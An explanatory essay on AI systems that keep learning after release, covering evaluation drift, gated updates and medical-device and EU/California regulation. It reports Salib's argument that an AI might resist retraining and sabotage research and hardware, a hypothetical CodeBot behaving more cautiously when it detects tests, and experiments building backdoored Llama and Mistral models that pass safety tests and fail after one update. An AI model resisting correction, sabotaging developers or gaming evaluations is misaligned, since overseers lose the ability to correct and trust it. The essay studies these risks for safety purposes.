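Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a capable AI may have good reason not to improve itself. Arguments about runaway growth often depend on the assumption that such an AI would choose to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, without claiming that it has feelings.

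People fear an AI that is more capable than they are and has different goals, and Salib argues that an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor. He gives the example of an AI whose developers reward it for making paper clips. During training it comes to value bending metal, which usually earns the reward. With further training, it might discover that casting clips in moulds is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The new system would make more clips, but the old one would consider it a failure because it would use up metal that the old system wanted to bend. Salib applies this argument both to an AI that lets further training update its own parameters and to one that builds a separate successor.

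Whether an AI would hold back from self-improvement depends on whether it can improve itself, recognise the risk, and align a successor with its present goals. Salib expects AIs to acquire the easiest of these abilities first. Most people can understand why a more powerful AI with different goals would be dangerous, far fewer can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that AIs will recognise the danger before they can improve themselves, and will then wait until they can do it safely. If AIs have any influence over AI progress, it would pause at roughly human level.

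The last condition matters a great deal for post-deployment learning, because CodeBot doesn't decide whether to learn from its users. Its developer's software collects the data and changes the weights, regardless of CodeBot's goals. Salib concedes that people could keep improving AI themselves, or with help from narrow systems that aren't aware of their own goals. He adds that people could simulate a superintelligence by running millions of copies of a human-level AI and letting them coordinate. This is close to the future Patel describes, and it wouldn't require any copy to choose to improve itself.

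The argument also requires an AI with a stable goal that further training could alter, and experiments on post-deployment learning haven't yet produced one. Even an AI with such a goal could become more capable with less risk to that goal by rewriting its own tools and instructions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, because this would leave its weights and any goals they contain unchanged.

If Salib is right about an AI's incentives, its reluctance to be retrained might prevent runaway improvement, but the AI would have the same reason to resist a developer who wanted to correct it. Salib imagines AIs corrupting research data, adding bugs to code and damaging hardware to stop people from building more powerful systems, which he suggests might protect humanity from superintelligence. But the same sabotage could stop a developer from restoring refusals the AI had lost or removing a harmful goal.

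## Why tests before an update cannot vouch for the model after it

Learning from users changes the weights that evaluators tested, even if it never leads to runaway improvement. After a small update on harmless data, the new model usually behaves like the old one, but for a mathematical reason, no test of the old model's answers can guarantee that it will.

### Same answers, different updates

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, ICML 2026) studies black-box tests, in which an evaluator sends a model inputs and sees only its outputs. The paper proves that two models can respond identically to every input and still behave differently after the same harmless update. This can happen because many settings of the weights produce the same outputs, but the effect of an update depends on the weights themselves.

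Two models with only two weights each, $a$ and $b$, illustrate this. Both compute $f(x) = abx$ for an input $x$. Model A has the weights 1 and 1, and model B has 10 and 0.1. In both cases $ab = 1$, so both models return their input unchanged, and no black-box test can tell them apart.

Now train each model for one step on a single example, where the input is 1 and the correct output is 2. The loss is half the squared error, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-2)^2$, and the step size is 0.1. Both models start with an output of 1, so the gradients are

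$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (ab-2)\,b = -b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (ab-2)\,a = -a.$$

The step therefore adds $0.1b$ to $a$ and $0.1a$ to $b$.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 1, 1 | 10, 0.1 |
| Output before | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after | 1.1, 1.1 | 10.01, 1.1 |
| Output after | 1.21 | 11.01 |

Model A's output moves slightly towards the target of 2, while model B's goes far past it. The output after the step is $1.01 + 0.1(a^2+b^2)$. A test before the update can reveal only the product $ab$, but the output after the step depends on $a^2+b^2$, which can be any number from 2 upwards when $ab = 1$. Someone who chose the weights deliberately could therefore make that output any number from 1.21 upwards.

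The theorem extends this to larger networks. Suppose an evaluator lists forbidden pairs of inputs and answers, such as a question about making a bomb paired with working instructions. A model is aligned, in the theorem's sense, if it never gives a forbidden answer, and robust if this stays true after one training step of any size on a given dataset. For any list and dataset, a model can be aligned without being robust, and no black-box test can establish that it is robust, even with unlimited questions.

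The proof splits the network's last linear layer into two matrices, $W_2W_1$, and inserts an invertible matrix $M$ and its inverse between them:

$$(W_2M)(M^{-1}W_1) = W_2W_1.$$

The outputs stay exactly the same, but the gradients change. Bakman and colleagues show that a suitable $M$ makes one step produce any chosen output for a chosen input. They make several assumptions:

- The argument starts from a robust network and replaces it with a simpler one that closely approximates it.
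- Training changes only the last two layers, which have no nonlinear operation between them, and the output is a single number.
- The loss is the squared error, although the researchers expect the result to hold for many other losses.
- The model gets at least one training example wrong, since otherwise the step would change nothing.
- The forbidden input must be related to the training data in a suitable way. Inside the network, its representation must not be at a right angle to the sum of the training examples weighted by their errors, and the two must not point along the same line after the first of the two layers.

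These conditions are mild for a proof that such a network exists, but they don't indicate how often one would occur. Under further conditions, a hidden layer of width $h$ can conceal up to $h-1$ forbidden answers (4,095 for a width of 4,096) that a single update releases together.

The theorem applies only to tests run before the update. A gate that tests the new checkpoint can detect changes in its answers, but a pass doesn't guarantee that the next checkpoint would pass too.

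### Language models that failed after one step

Bakman and colleagues tested whether language models can behave this way by building versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, designed to pass tests and then fail them after an update. The update was one training step on 32 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The table gives percentages before and after that step. The harmful requests come from a public test called AdvBench, and the private facts are about invented people.

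| Model | Safe answers to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Private facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 97.5 → 97.3 | 58.8 → 58.2 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama, built to fail | 95.4 → 8.5 | 54.9 → 6.2 | 0 → 100 |
| Mistral, as released | 85.2 → 80.9 | 63.5 → 67.2 | 12.5 → 15.0 |
| Mistral, built to fail | 94.8 → 4.4 | 61.4 → 12.6 | 0 → 100 |

Before the update, the sabotaged Mistral refused more harmful requests than the original, so a company comparing their safety scores would have preferred it. The damage also lasted, since only 18.5% of the sabotaged Llama's answers to the harmful requests were safe after 200 steps on the same 32 examples.

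The effect of an update depended on the training data and the size of the step. Other Alpaca examples had nearly the same effect on the sabotaged Llama, but after one step on school mathematics problems it still answered 92.3% of the harmful requests safely. The mathematics problems also triggered the failure in a version built for a step ten times larger. With steps ten times smaller than in the main experiment, the researchers could not produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them afterwards.

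They also conclude that larger models can hide more, but they didn't compare models of different sizes. They used one 3-billion-parameter model and varied the size of its LoRA adapter, the small set of weights that training could change. The number of random strings the model could conceal until an update grew roughly in proportion to the adapter's size. This supports the mathematical prediction that more trainable weights leave more room to hide things, though a random string is much simpler than a harmful behavior.

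### Whether such models arise by accident

Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training commonly produces such models. The models as released stayed close to their original scores in almost every comparison. The two-weight example also gives a reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce model B. With an input of 1, an error of $e$ and a step size of $\eta$, one training step multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by $1-\eta^2e^2$. For model B, this difference falls from 99.99 to 98.99. Small steps reduce the imbalance slightly, so training could reach model B only from weights that were already lopsided. Language models are far more complicated, so the calculation is only suggestive.

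Milder versions arise without a saboteur. After 25 adjustments, the Llama model that Guo and colleagues trained on 100 harmless examples stopped refusing most of the requests it had previously refused. Gradual damage over many steps is well documented, though accidental collapse after one step seems unlikely.

Sabotage is a more realistic concern for a company that downloads someone else's weights and then trains them on its own users' data. Black-box tests of the downloaded model could miss the danger. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification must consider the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after an update. To check the behaviour after an update, a company could train a copy for a few steps and test it before any customer used it. The trial data would have to resemble the real data, because a trial with mathematics problems would have missed the fault in the sabotaged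 Llama.

### How CodeBot's test report goes out of date

Test results become outdated more gradually in the case of CodeBot, a hypothetical system that Fazl Barez invented for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Before launch, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, has only limited ability to help exploit known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. Conversations with security researchers then increase its knowledge of exploits, and pushback from users weakens its refusals, so the first two findings become unreliable.

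CodeBot might also learn to recognise a test. Evaluators tend to write formal questions and probe systematically, and CodeBot could become more cautious when it detects these signs than it is in everyday use. This would be harder to correct than an outdated result, because repeating the old tests might produce the old scores even if CodeBot behaved differently for its users.

Barez says a test result for a learning model has a "half-life". A developer could respond by testing more often, but if the test conversations enter the data CodeBot learns from, training may teach it to pass the tests without making it safer. Switching learning off during a test and discarding the conversations could reduce this risk.

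According to the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, current evaluations are also too expensive to repeat continually. It gives the example of every Fortune 500 company updating its own model every minute, which would produce about 263 million checkpoints a year. The keynote suggests metamorphic testing as one cheaper method. This checks whether a relationship between answers still holds. For instance, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, and a tester can check this even after the laws have changed.

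Barez proposes setting bounds on drift, keeping detailed logs of what a model has learned, separating the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn, and having regulators monitor models continuously. He also hopes researchers will learn to track the internal features that implement refusal. Checking 50 known features after every batch of updates could be faster than trying thousands of prompts, and might reveal damage before behaviour changes. None of these methods is mature, but he considers continual learning at scale in the leading models fairly distant by AI standards.

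### What a drift bound should measure

The simplest drift bound, a limit on how far the weights may move, would not reliably limit changes in behaviour. In the two-weight example, replacing model A with model B moves the weights by about 9 and changes no output. Model B's training step moves them by only about 1 but raises its output from 1 to 11.

A better bound would compare behaviour. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when an AI system should answer, abstain or pass a request to a person, uses a simple measure. A developer gives the same $N$ requests to two consecutive versions and counts the number $m$ for which they choose different outcomes. The estimated drift is

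$$D = \frac{m}{N}.$$

If 20 outcomes change in a test of 1,000 requests, the drift is 2%. Some of the changes may be improvements, so the measure is mainly useful for finding requests to inspect. It also misses changes in content. If CodeBot answers a request both before and after an update, the measure records no change, even if the new answer contains a security hole.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss slow accumulation like that which Guo and colleagues found with LoRA. If each update changes 0.1% of the outcomes, always for requests that no earlier update affected, every comparison shows very little change. Yet after 100 updates, 10% of the outcomes differ from those the evaluators first saw. *ContinualDrive*, the benchmark for self-driving planners, avoids this by scoring updates against the starting checkpoint. It also counts the individual cases that got worse,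 so improvements elsewhere can't hide them.

Test results can be misleading because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks whether a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% would be real. If we assume a test of 1,000 independent questions, the count would rise from 4 to 9. The standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{4+9} \approx 3.6$, so chance could easily explain a gap of five answers.

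Kaplan proposes first checking the test by comparing two samples of answers from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. To see how small a shift the test could detect, he then trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With a modest number of questions, the test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers, so asking more questions improved precision more than using a better AI judge.

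In a preliminary run across seven aspects of alignment, the average score did not change, although the model had shifted on self-interest and on acceptance of human oversight. A limit on drift in the average score would have missed both shifts.

When one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its own training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a model could pass a test in one setting and fail in another without a further update. Kaplan's experiment deliberately used bad advice for training, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary product update would create such a gap.

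A developer also has to decide how often to test. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) compared tests after every update with tests after every 10, 100 and 1,000 updates. The most frequent tests revealed sharp drops in performance when a network moved to a new task. A developer who tested only at the end of a long sequence of updates could miss such a drop if the network had recovered by then, but users would still have experienced it.

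### The arithmetic of frequent updates

If a developer released a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, it would release about 1,750 in a year. Suppose each has a chance $p$ of introducing a harmful change, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful change in $n$ updates is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Assume that $p$ is 1 in 1,000. The chance over a year is then about 83%. If a gate catches nine harmful changes in ten, $p$ falls to 1 in 10,000 and the yearly chance to about 16%. These inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration, since nobody has measured either rate for a commercial model. The same assumptions give these results for other schedules:

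| Updates in a year | No gate | Gate catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 26 | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 365 | 31% | 3.6% |
| 1,750 | 83% | 16% |

On these numbers, without a gate, the chance that no harmful change had occurred would fall to 50% after about 693 updates, or 144 days. The gate would extend this period, Barez's half-life, to almost four years.

The table may exaggerate the benefit of updating less often. A monthly update could contain as much training as about 146 five-hour updates. Its risk would then be close to 14%, and the yearly risk would again be 83%. The advantage of a monthly schedule is the time it leaves for better tests. If a month-long evaluation caught 99 in 100 harmful changes, the yearly risk would fall to about 1.6%.

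The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If a flawed reward causes a fault, the next round of training will probably reproduce it. Suppose the gate rejects a faulty checkpoint 90% of the time, and the developer keeps retraining with the same reward and resubmitting. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one faulty checkpoint has passed is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Developers would need to investigate why a checkpoint failed before trying again. A gate with no test for the fault, like the one GPT-4o passed in April 2025, would pass the faulty checkpoint every time.

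If 1,000 customers each had a copy of the model that learned on its own, with the same updates and the same gate, a harmful change could be expected in about 160 copies each year. Each would affect fewer people than a fault in a shared model, but someone would have to test 1.75 million checkpoints.

### Testing where a model may go

Because of numbers like these, Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every step of a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. They propose evaluating trajectories instead, meaning the paths that a system's capabilities and propensities follow as it gains experience. Evaluators would map the behaviours a system could reach and forecast where a particular copy is heading.

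To build the map, evaluators would run many copies of the model in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before release. Some copies would receive experiences written in advance, some would talk to simulated users who reacted to their answers, and others would choose their own tasks. At regular intervals the evaluators would switch off learning and test each copy. For CodeBot, they might simulate six months with polite programmers, frustrated programmers and attackers, and record how its refusals changed in each case.

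The records would then be used to train a predictive monitor, a program that forecasts a system's behaviour from its current state and its likely next experiences. The monitor should also estimate its own uncertainty, so that a developer can stop the system's learning when the forecasts become unreliable.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles, both familiar from the study of physical systems. The first is that in a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny difference between two starting points grows exponentially. If a difference of one part in a million doubled with every update, it would be as large as the original quantity after 20 updates, or about four days if updates came every five hours. A monitor trained in the sandbox would then give poor forecasts for a real copy that had started almost identically.

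The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, called attractors. CodeBot, for example, might become cautious if its early users reward warnings, or reckless if they reward speed. Either habit could then reinforce itself as users who disliked it stopped using the product. Testing in a sandbox with only patient simulated users would reveal the cautious state but not the reckless one.

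In both cases, evidence of danger is easier to get than evidence of safety. Two copies that diverge are enough to show sensitivity, and one copy that ends up somewhere new reveals another attractor. But a thousand well-behaved runs don't rule out a rare sequence of experiences that leads elsewhere, and an attacker can search for such a sequence.

Developers could choose learning methods that reduce these problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that bring nearby states closer together. Developers could also limit how long a system accumulates experience to the period over which forecasts are reliable, and install circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer track the system.

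The preprint answers several alternative views:

- Some may doubt that anyone can design a general-purpose learning system without these obstacles. The researchers accept that this is possible, but reply that only experiments on existing systems can settle it.
- Evaluators already can't test every agent that users might build around a model. The researchers agree, and regard trajectory tests as part of the answer to that problem too.
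- Output filters might seem sufficient. Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep them for clearly harmful text, but a filter may miss a new ability or tendency, or detect it too late.
- Evaluators already try to find out what a model could become, by fine-tuning it and attacking it before release. According to the preprint, this has a similar aim but ignores information about what a particular copy will experience.
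- Older research on systems that learn one defined task after another tests them thoroughly after each step. That isn't practical when a system can do almost anything and learns differently for every user.

The reply about output filters is persuasive, because the failures in the experiments on further training were often gradual changes in ordinary-looking behaviour. The answer to the first view defends the proposal less well, because it leaves open whether trajectory evaluation can work for the systems that need it most. The claim that step-by-step testing is infeasible also applies mainly to separate copies of a model. Cursor updated one shared model and tested every checkpoint, so a developer of that kind of product can test each step and use forecasts as well.

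### Is an untested model a hazard in itself?

A sceptic could argue that an outdated test report is harmless. If an update changes CodeBot's weights but leaves its goals and abilities as they were, the report still describes its behaviour accurately. On this view, an untested model matters only because goal drift or a capability jump might have gone undetected.

This is too narrow, because an update could disable a safeguard without changing the model's goals or abilities. Some safeguards read a model's internal numbers rather than its answers. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studies classifiers that detect toxic text from a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a passage. A developer trains such a classifier on one version of the model and usually assumes that the next will represent text similarly. In the two-weight example, suppose a safeguard reads the intermediate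 value $ax$ and raises an alarm when it exceeds 5. For an input of 1, this value is 1 in model A and 10 in model B, so the safeguard raises an alarm only for B, although the two models give identical answers.

Ordinary faults can also appear after an update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual comparison of several Claude models, in which some newer versions failed tasks with structured data, added unwanted wrapping to their output or used the wrong programming language. A database function written by one model passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which the paper presents as a sign of silent changes in the infrastructure. Faults like these can break a hospital's software or expose its records, but it would be a stretch to call them goal drift, let alone a capability jump.

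The sceptic is right that the harm still comes from a change in the model or in how it works with its safeguards. Without a test, that change is harder to notice and correct. An untested model is therefore a separate hazard in that it covers more failures than goal drift and capability jumps do, and can justify a test before anyone has evidence of either. How serious the hazard is still depends on what might have changed.

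Suppose a harmful change to a small autocomplete model would cost $100,000. At the assumed risk of 1 in 1,000 per update, an evaluation that catches nine in ten such changes would save $90 per update on average, so spending $10,000 on it each time would be wasteful. If the model could help someone attack a power grid and the harm would cost $1 billion, the same evaluation would save an average of $900,000 per update, far more than it costs.

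## Medical devices and the EU AI Act: approving changes in advance

A faulty update to a medical device could injure people, and regulators already decide which devices companies may sell. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union have both written rules for AI that changes after approval, and neither prohibits it from learning. A manufacturer can describe future changes and the tests each one must pass in its initial application, then make those changes without seeking approval again.

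### From locked algorithms to planned changes

The FDA described the problem in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The paper distinguishes "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use and always give the same result for the same input, from "adaptive" algorithms, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process. With an adaptive algorithm, the same scan could lead to a different result in June than in January. The paper also separates learning, which determines how the algorithm should change, from updating, which delivers the new version to users. In a gated update, the new version is tested between these two steps.

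The AI devices the FDA had authorised by then typically used locked algorithms. A manufacturer needed a new review for any change that significantly affected a device's performance or safety. This requirement suited older products. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) points out that drugs and traditional devices are often logistically difficult to change, whereas software can be changed quickly and easily. For a device that learned daily, the manufacturer might have had to submit a new application each day.

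The FDA proposed that companies specify their intended changes in advance, with a protocol for making them, but warned that it might need new legal powers. Congress granted those powers in December 2022. The FDA can now authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, and a change that follows the plan needs no further application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025) explains what a plan should contain.

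### What goes into a plan

A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each change and the reason for it. It states how often the manufacturer expects to make updates, whether a person or software will carry them out, and whether every device will change in the same way or adapt to its own hospital or patient.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
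- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, and then of all the changes together.

The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* finds the same three parts in the 2025 version and stresses that an authorised plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning.

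Two of the recommendations address problems that would also weaken a gate for CodeBot. The first problem is small losses adding up over successive versions, so the manufacturer should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the version before it. The second is repeated resubmission of a faulty model. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

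### Changes that need a new application

The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices, three of which appear in the table.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that cuts false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the listed specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients instead of clinicians |
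| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

The ventilator example shows that a manufacturer must still test a listed change in the way it promised. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the agency can treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and may seize it or seek an injunction. Every planned change must also stay within the device's intended use. Most changes to the plan itself require a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

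The intensive-care alarm is the closest of these examples to a capability jump. The manufacturer retrains the model to detect instability better and discovers that the model can now also predict instability. Because the manufacturer wants to add prediction to the device's official uses, it must apply again. The example doesn't cover a manufacturer that notices the new ability and never advertises it. This gap may not matter much for a hospital alarm, but it would for CodeBot, because an ability to break into networks is dangerous whether or not the developer advertises it.

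### One device that changed under its plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a plan for later changes. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe the second version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. This version adds another neural network and takes account of the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. At least one of the paper's authors is affiliated with IMVARIA.

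They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the device identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the device clears.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

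The plan required only that the new version pass a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a loss larger than a margin fixed in advance, in this case ten percentage points. Both confidence intervals lie well above −10, so the update passed. But both include zero, so the test does not establish an improvement.

The two versions gave the same result for 96.7% of the patients and different results for ten. Version 2 was right about six more patients overall, so the update must have corrected eight mistakes and introduced two. Few chatbot developers could describe an update's effects this precisely, because they have no list of correct answers to most of what their users ask.

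The ten-point margin is generous. Version 1 found 41% of the patients with the disease, so a loss of ten points would mean missing about a quarter of those it used to find. The margin would be more dangerous if a manufacturer compared each update only with the previous version. Four updates that each lost three points of sensitivity could all pass, but together they would lower the device's sensitivity by 12 points. Statisticians call this gradual decline through repeated approvals "bio-creep". Comparing each update with the original version limits the total loss only if the test includes enough patients to measure it.

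Fibresolve is a good example of a planned change that needed no new application, but it is a poor example of a learning device. IMVARIA trained the new network on the same collection of patients it had used for version 1, so the device did not learn from its use in hospitals.

### How many plans allow automatic updates?

The FDA says it will consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go. But according to Healthcare Dive, an agency official told an advisory committee that the FDA had authorised no adaptive AI device as of November 2024. The current number is probably small, but it isn't publicly known because later published counts don't separate automatic updates from manual ones. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for supervising adaptive medical AI, notes that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices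 by June 2026, and that manufacturers generally lock their devices after authorisation.

Plans of any kind are still uncommon. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168, or 16.7%. Inconsistent records may explain some of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, examined 34 radiology devices with plans and found that the FDA's database was inconsistent with the individual summaries for nine of them.

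The public also learns little about what the plans permit. Apple's plan for a watch feature that detects irregular heart rhythms lists software changes that define "the region of potential changes" to its algorithms, according to Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*. That resembles a drift bound, but the public summary shows little of it. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of the plans Dabek and colleagues studied disclosed all four elements they looked for. For the radiology devices, no public summary mentioned continuous monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining.

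The American system therefore allows learning after release, but there is almost no public evidence on how well its safeguards work when a device learns continuously.

### How the EU AI Act treats a system that keeps learning

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act classifies most medical AI as high-risk and adds its requirements to existing European law on medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy, data and human oversight.

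Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

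Suppose a hospital's triage software learns from local patients. If its provider had planned monthly retraining and documented the limits on it, an update within those limits would need no new assessment. The provider would need a new assessment if the software also began to recommend treatments, because that would be an unplanned change of purpose.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed a plan must be, and that its idea of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in European device law. A provider might write only that it will "retrain the model to improve performance". If an assessor accepted that, the exception would cover almost any update. The FDA's advice to link each change to a particular test would make such a vague plan harder to approve.

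European device law has discouraged learning after deployment. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an update may trigger a new assessment, and the cost often leads manufacturers to sell devices with static models. The reform would add change control plans to device law, but these would cover only changes that manufacturers can anticipate, and for innovative medical AI they often cannot.

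Article 15 of the Act also addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible, and take suitable measures to deal with any that occur.

For example, suppose software decides which patients need a biopsy and learns only from the biopsy results. In each of two groups, 100 people have a disease, but the software flags 80 of them in the first group and 50 in the second. Everyone it flags has a biopsy, so its new training data contain fewer confirmed cases from the second group. It may then learn that the disease is rarer in that group and flag even fewer of those patients next time. The provider could prevent this by arranging biopsies or follow-up for a random sample of the patients the software did not flag.

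This provision comes closest to addressing the faults that user feedback produces in chatbots. But it applies only to high-risk systems and mainly addresses biased outputs, so it might not have covered the GPT-4o update in which the model learned to flatter people.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including these duties, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

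### General-purpose models and California's SB 53

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and these rules don't require a conformity assessment before release. Providers must keep their technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it and reduce its risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

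The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count a model that its provider trains further as the same model, so CodeBot would not become a new one each time it learned from its users. Its developer's duties would continue, but no single update would clearly require a fresh evaluation. If another company modifies the model, it counts as the provider of a new model only when its training uses more than a third of the original computing power. Computing power is a poor measure of changes in behaviour. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the 25 adjustments that removed most of a Llama model's refusals would have used a tiny fraction of that threshold.

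California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, comes closer to regulating updates. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. In effect, each company sets its own drift bound. Its reasoning is public, but it can choose a loose bound or judge each small update separately without needing an official's approval.

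Both laws use computing-power thresholds to identify the models that deserve the most attention. Wilf-Townsend argues that these thresholds will become less reliable if models gain abilities through use. If each user's copy learns separately, a regulator would also have to decide which copies to examine. Liability for harm done by one of those copies is a separate question.

### The hazard behind the rules

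The medical rules mainly address the risk that the product people use differs from the one an authority assessed. According to *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, the American and European approval systems were both designed for a frozen product, while a self-evolving agent changes after approval. The rules aren't based on the idea that learning will make a device malicious or superintelligent. A lung-scan classifier has no evident goals, and nobody expects it to improve itself without limit, but a less accurate version could still delay a patient's treatment by months.

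The rules also address some other hazards incidentally. A limit on intended use can stop a manufacturer from selling a new ability without review, and repeatedly comparing the product with its original version can reveal a gradual decline. Both safeguards require a clear description of what the product is supposed to do.

### Could a chatbot have a change control plan?

Fibresolve has one purpose, and biopsies and long-term follow-up show whether its results were right. Its manufacturer could therefore describe a change in a sentence and check it on 300 patients. The requirement that changes stay within the intended use restricts a medical device more than any other limit, but it would restrict a chatbot very little, because nearly everything a general-purpose model could learn to do falls within its intended use.

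It also has no single error rate. A developer could set a ten-point margin for correct answers to maths problems, but nobody would accept a ten-point increase in successful requests for help with a weapon. The acceptable rate for such answers is so low that measuring it takes a very large test. If a model gives no dangerous answers in $n$ independent trials, the highest rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly

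$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 trials, the size of the Fibresolve test, produced no dangerous answers, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 trials with no dangerous answers. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of request in the test.

The GPT-4o update shows how a model could become flattering under a plan approved in advance. OpenAI could have listed "make better use of user feedback" as a planned change and promised to run its usual tests. The update would have complied with this plan, because none of the required tests measured flattery. A more specific plan, such as one to reduce factual errors, might have excluded a new reward based on thumbs-up ratings. But it would also have excluded much of the open-ended improvement that makes learning from users attractive.

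The best reply is that a plan for a general-purpose model could specify what must stay the same instead of listing everything that may change. There is a precedent in the FDA's guidance, which asks manufacturers to check that an update preserves specifications it was not meant to affect. CodeBot's developer could commit to several conditions:

- CodeBot learns only from listed sources, such as accepted code and the results of automated tests, and never from complaints about refusals.
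- Each new checkpoint must refuse at least as many harmful requests as the originally assessed model, within a narrow margin.
- Its ability to attack computer systems must stay below a fixed score.
- If its answers differ too much from those of the assessed model, the developer stops the updates and arranges a full evaluation.
- The developer keeps the last approved checkpoint ready to restore.

These conditions don't require anyone to predict what CodeBot will learn about programming. They also move regulation earlier. Wilf-Townsend raises this option when he suggests that regulators might control how developers allow their models to change.

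This answers much, but not all, of the objection. A list of fixed properties can include refusals and hacking skill because people already know to worry about them. In early 2025 it would probably have omitted flattery, and it would not have included goblins. The fourth condition offers some protection against surprises, but only if the comparison includes the kinds of conversation in which they appear. A regulator also couldn't approve the plan once and rely on it indefinitely, because tests of the original model can't guarantee how it will respond to later training. The developer would have to test every checkpoint, as Cursor did with Composer.

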